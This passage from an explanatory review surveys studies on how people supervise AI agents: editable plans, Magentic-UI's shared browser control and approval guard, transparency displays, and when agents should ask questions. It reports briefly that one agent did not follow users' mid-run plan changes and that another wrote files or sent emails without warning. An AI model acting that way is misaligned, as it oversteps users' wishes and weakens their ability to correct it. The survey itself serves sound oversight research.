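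Unlike the chat, the new tools also let people edit the code and ask questions about it in a side panel. These features may explain some of the added feeling of control. One participant complained about having to write another prompt in the chat to fix code they could have corrected directly. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that people reported perceived control, and that researchers still need to measure actual control.

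When a user changed an early assumption, the tools rewrote everything after it and dropped any corrections the user had made there, a drawback that a plain chat doesn't have. For example, someone who had fixed the sub-brands in the third step and then changed how the first step cleaned the ratings would have to fix the sub-brands again. The tools kept the old version in a separate tab, but some people still avoided changing early steps because they feared losing later work. One suggested that the tools should only highlight the parts that a change affected.

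Some people also disliked not knowing what Stepwise would do next. Phasewise showed the whole plan, but gave them more to read at once.

### Taking over while the agent works

Users who edit a plan or an assumption have to anticipate problems, but many problems appear only during the work, such as a product being out of stock. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets people share control throughout a job with an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

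The user and the agent first agree on a plan. While the agent works, its browser is visible in the same window, and the user can pause it, click on the page themselves and hand control back. The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first. Before each action, a guard checks whether it needs the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

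The researchers first tested the prototype, with a language model playing the user, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. The agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly alone and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person. It asked this user for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. With a simulated user who had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, the agent answered 42.6 per cent correctly.

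These gains are weak evidence of how well a person would supervise the agent. The simulated user supplied a final answer when the agent gave none, which happened in 18 per cent of tasks for the user with extra information. If most of those answers were right, they would explain much of the 21.6-point gain. Mozannar and colleagues consider the gains a lower bound on the value of human help because real people can step in whenever they like, but they can also look away, misread the screen or accept a wrong answer.

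In a separate study, 12 people used the prototype to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes, all at the same time. They often edited the plan to add their own preferences, and took over the browser when the agent was slow or made a mistake. The agent did not always follow changes they made to the plan during the run. Several participants wanted to go back to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there.

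Six of the 12 participants thought the guard didn't need to request approval before adding something to a shopping cart, though people supported approval for payments and emails. Four wanted the option to change the plan at that point, as well as to approve or refuse. If users can only approve or refuse, they can stop a bad action but must find another way to say what they want instead.

Being able to take over at any moment only helps if people do it, and some participants noticed problems without intervening. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". Another noticed that a recipe was missing and decided that five were probably enough. Accepting five recipes is reasonable if the sixth doesn't matter, but relying on the wrong site could make the whole calculation wrong.

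Participants generally found the prototype easy to use, but only five of the 12 said they would like to use it often. Their main complaint was that it was slow. Nobody tried a version without the shared controls, so the study can't show whether those controls improved the results or how much time they added.

### Showing what the automation is doing

A display could have shown the 747's pilot how hard the autopilot was working to make up for the failing engine. Researchers call this transparency. In other fields, such as computer networking, a "transparent" system is one that works so smoothly that users don't notice it.

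Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that make automation visible, using licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In the first two experiments, the displays covered automation of individual parts of the plant, including controllers, which hold a value such as pressure steady, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The results supported the idea that these displays improve human performance. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

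The third experiment changed the displays as well as the automation, so it does not show that transparency stops working at high levels of automation. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites a 2009 simulator experiment, probably the same one, as evidence that such displays can overload operators and distract them from their main work. The automation in that experiment took the plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant.

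The displays may also have had little to improve, because operators may never have fallen out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when this had happened. They found 17 probable cases, but concluded after an expert review that the expected decline in performance was absent.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments, mostly on military decision aids, that tested displays based on a particular model. The model calls for showing users the automation's goals, reasoning and predicted results. The displays sometimes improved performance and trust, but had weak or no effects on situation awareness.

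Some automation works well without being visible, but silent operation is much riskier when the user may have to take over. Electronic stability control silently corrects a skidding car and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from watching it work. Boeing treated MCAS on the 737 MAX the same way. Its designers considered a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed, but merged it with the warning for another system.

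### Letting users choose

If displays can both inform and distract, users might do better by choosing how much to see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments with an aid that recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. In the first, 73 students each completed 150 missions, and the aid was right 80 per cent of the time. The basic display showed how the aid weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The detailed display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle, so a careful user could see if the aid had ignored rain or miscalculated its effect.

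When people could choose whether to open the detailed display, they did so on 41 per cent of missions. They opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate, which is not very surprising because always showing the details didn't either in these experiments, though it did speed up decisions. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with their earlier work, they found that more detail did improve accuracy. Choice might therefore be more useful on tasks where the details help more.

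*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw, points out that a person might be willing to delegate scheduling but not sending email. It also notes that earlier research had not systematically examined how people adjust delegation to a task's privacy, stakes and reversibility. Participants reported being surprised when the agent wrote files or sent emails without warning. To choose a level of automation sensibly, users have to know what the agent might do at that level, which is hard with a general-purpose agent because it can do so many things.

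### When the agent should ask

An agent can reduce the need for supervision by asking about unclear instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before finding that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the start would have avoided that wasted work. In other tasks, the agent may have done something irreversible by the time it asks.

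An agent can't always ask everything at the start, because some questions only arise during the work, when the user may be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests rules for an agent system that handles four tasks at once for one person, who in some trials is available only a quarter of the time. The agents have to decide whether to search for an answer, carry on working or ask. But a script that always gives the correct answer plays the part of the person, so the tests can't show how questions affect a real user.

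Clarifying questions may make users less careful when they review the response. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered an AI's clarifying questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing its response, compared with 80.7 seconds for people who hadn't. They spent less time on both right and wrong responses. They also opened sources for 37 per cent of responses, compared with 46 per cent, although this difference was not significant. The shorter reviews may be partly justified, since clearer instructions make a correct response more likely. But a user who has told an agent exactly which customer records to delete still has to check that it selected the right ones.

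Checking a long run is difficult even for a careful user. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a tool for checking web agents' work afterwards, observes that live monitoring suits many users poorly because they delegate work so they can pay less attention. A full record of the run can include dozens of failed searches irrelevant to the answer. Links to the agent's sources may not help much either. If the agent sorted hotels by price and filtered by location, the link may open the page without those settings, and the user has to recreate them before checking the result.

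### How the four designs compare

| Design | User control | Understanding | Correction | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Users could change any step before the run | Most people still trusted flawed plans | Users repaired some flawed plans and spoiled some correct ones | More mental effort, and longer sessions when users also supervised the run |
| Steps with editable assumptions | Users felt more in control | Users found the work easier to check | Users missed fewer mistakes, possibly by chance | Slightly slower, possibly by chance |
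| Shared control during the run | Users could take over at any point, but the agent ignored some changes to the plan | Some users lost track when they returned to a task | Large gains with a simulated user, but some people accepted mistakes they had noticed | Users complained of delays |
| Displays of the automation | No new way to intervene | Weak or no effect on awareness in most military experiments | Crews performed better with component automation, but not with procedure automation | Displays could distract operators |

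These designs gave users more opportunities to intervene, but improved the results less reliably. Stepwise and Phasewise made people feel more in control without a clear gain in accuracy. Editing the plan gave people more say over the alarms but made the outcome worse. Supervising the assistant as it worked helped with the trip to Japan, where the mistake was easier to see once the assistant had chosen an itinerary.

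The designs also help catch different mistakes. A plan or a list of assumptions can reveal a misunderstanding about "old customers" before any work begins. If the plan is correctly to delete closed accounts but the agent writes a command that selects the wrong records, the user needs a check during the run. Few people would spot the error from the command alone, but an approval request showing that the command would delete 4,000 of 5,000 customers could alert almost anyone who read it.
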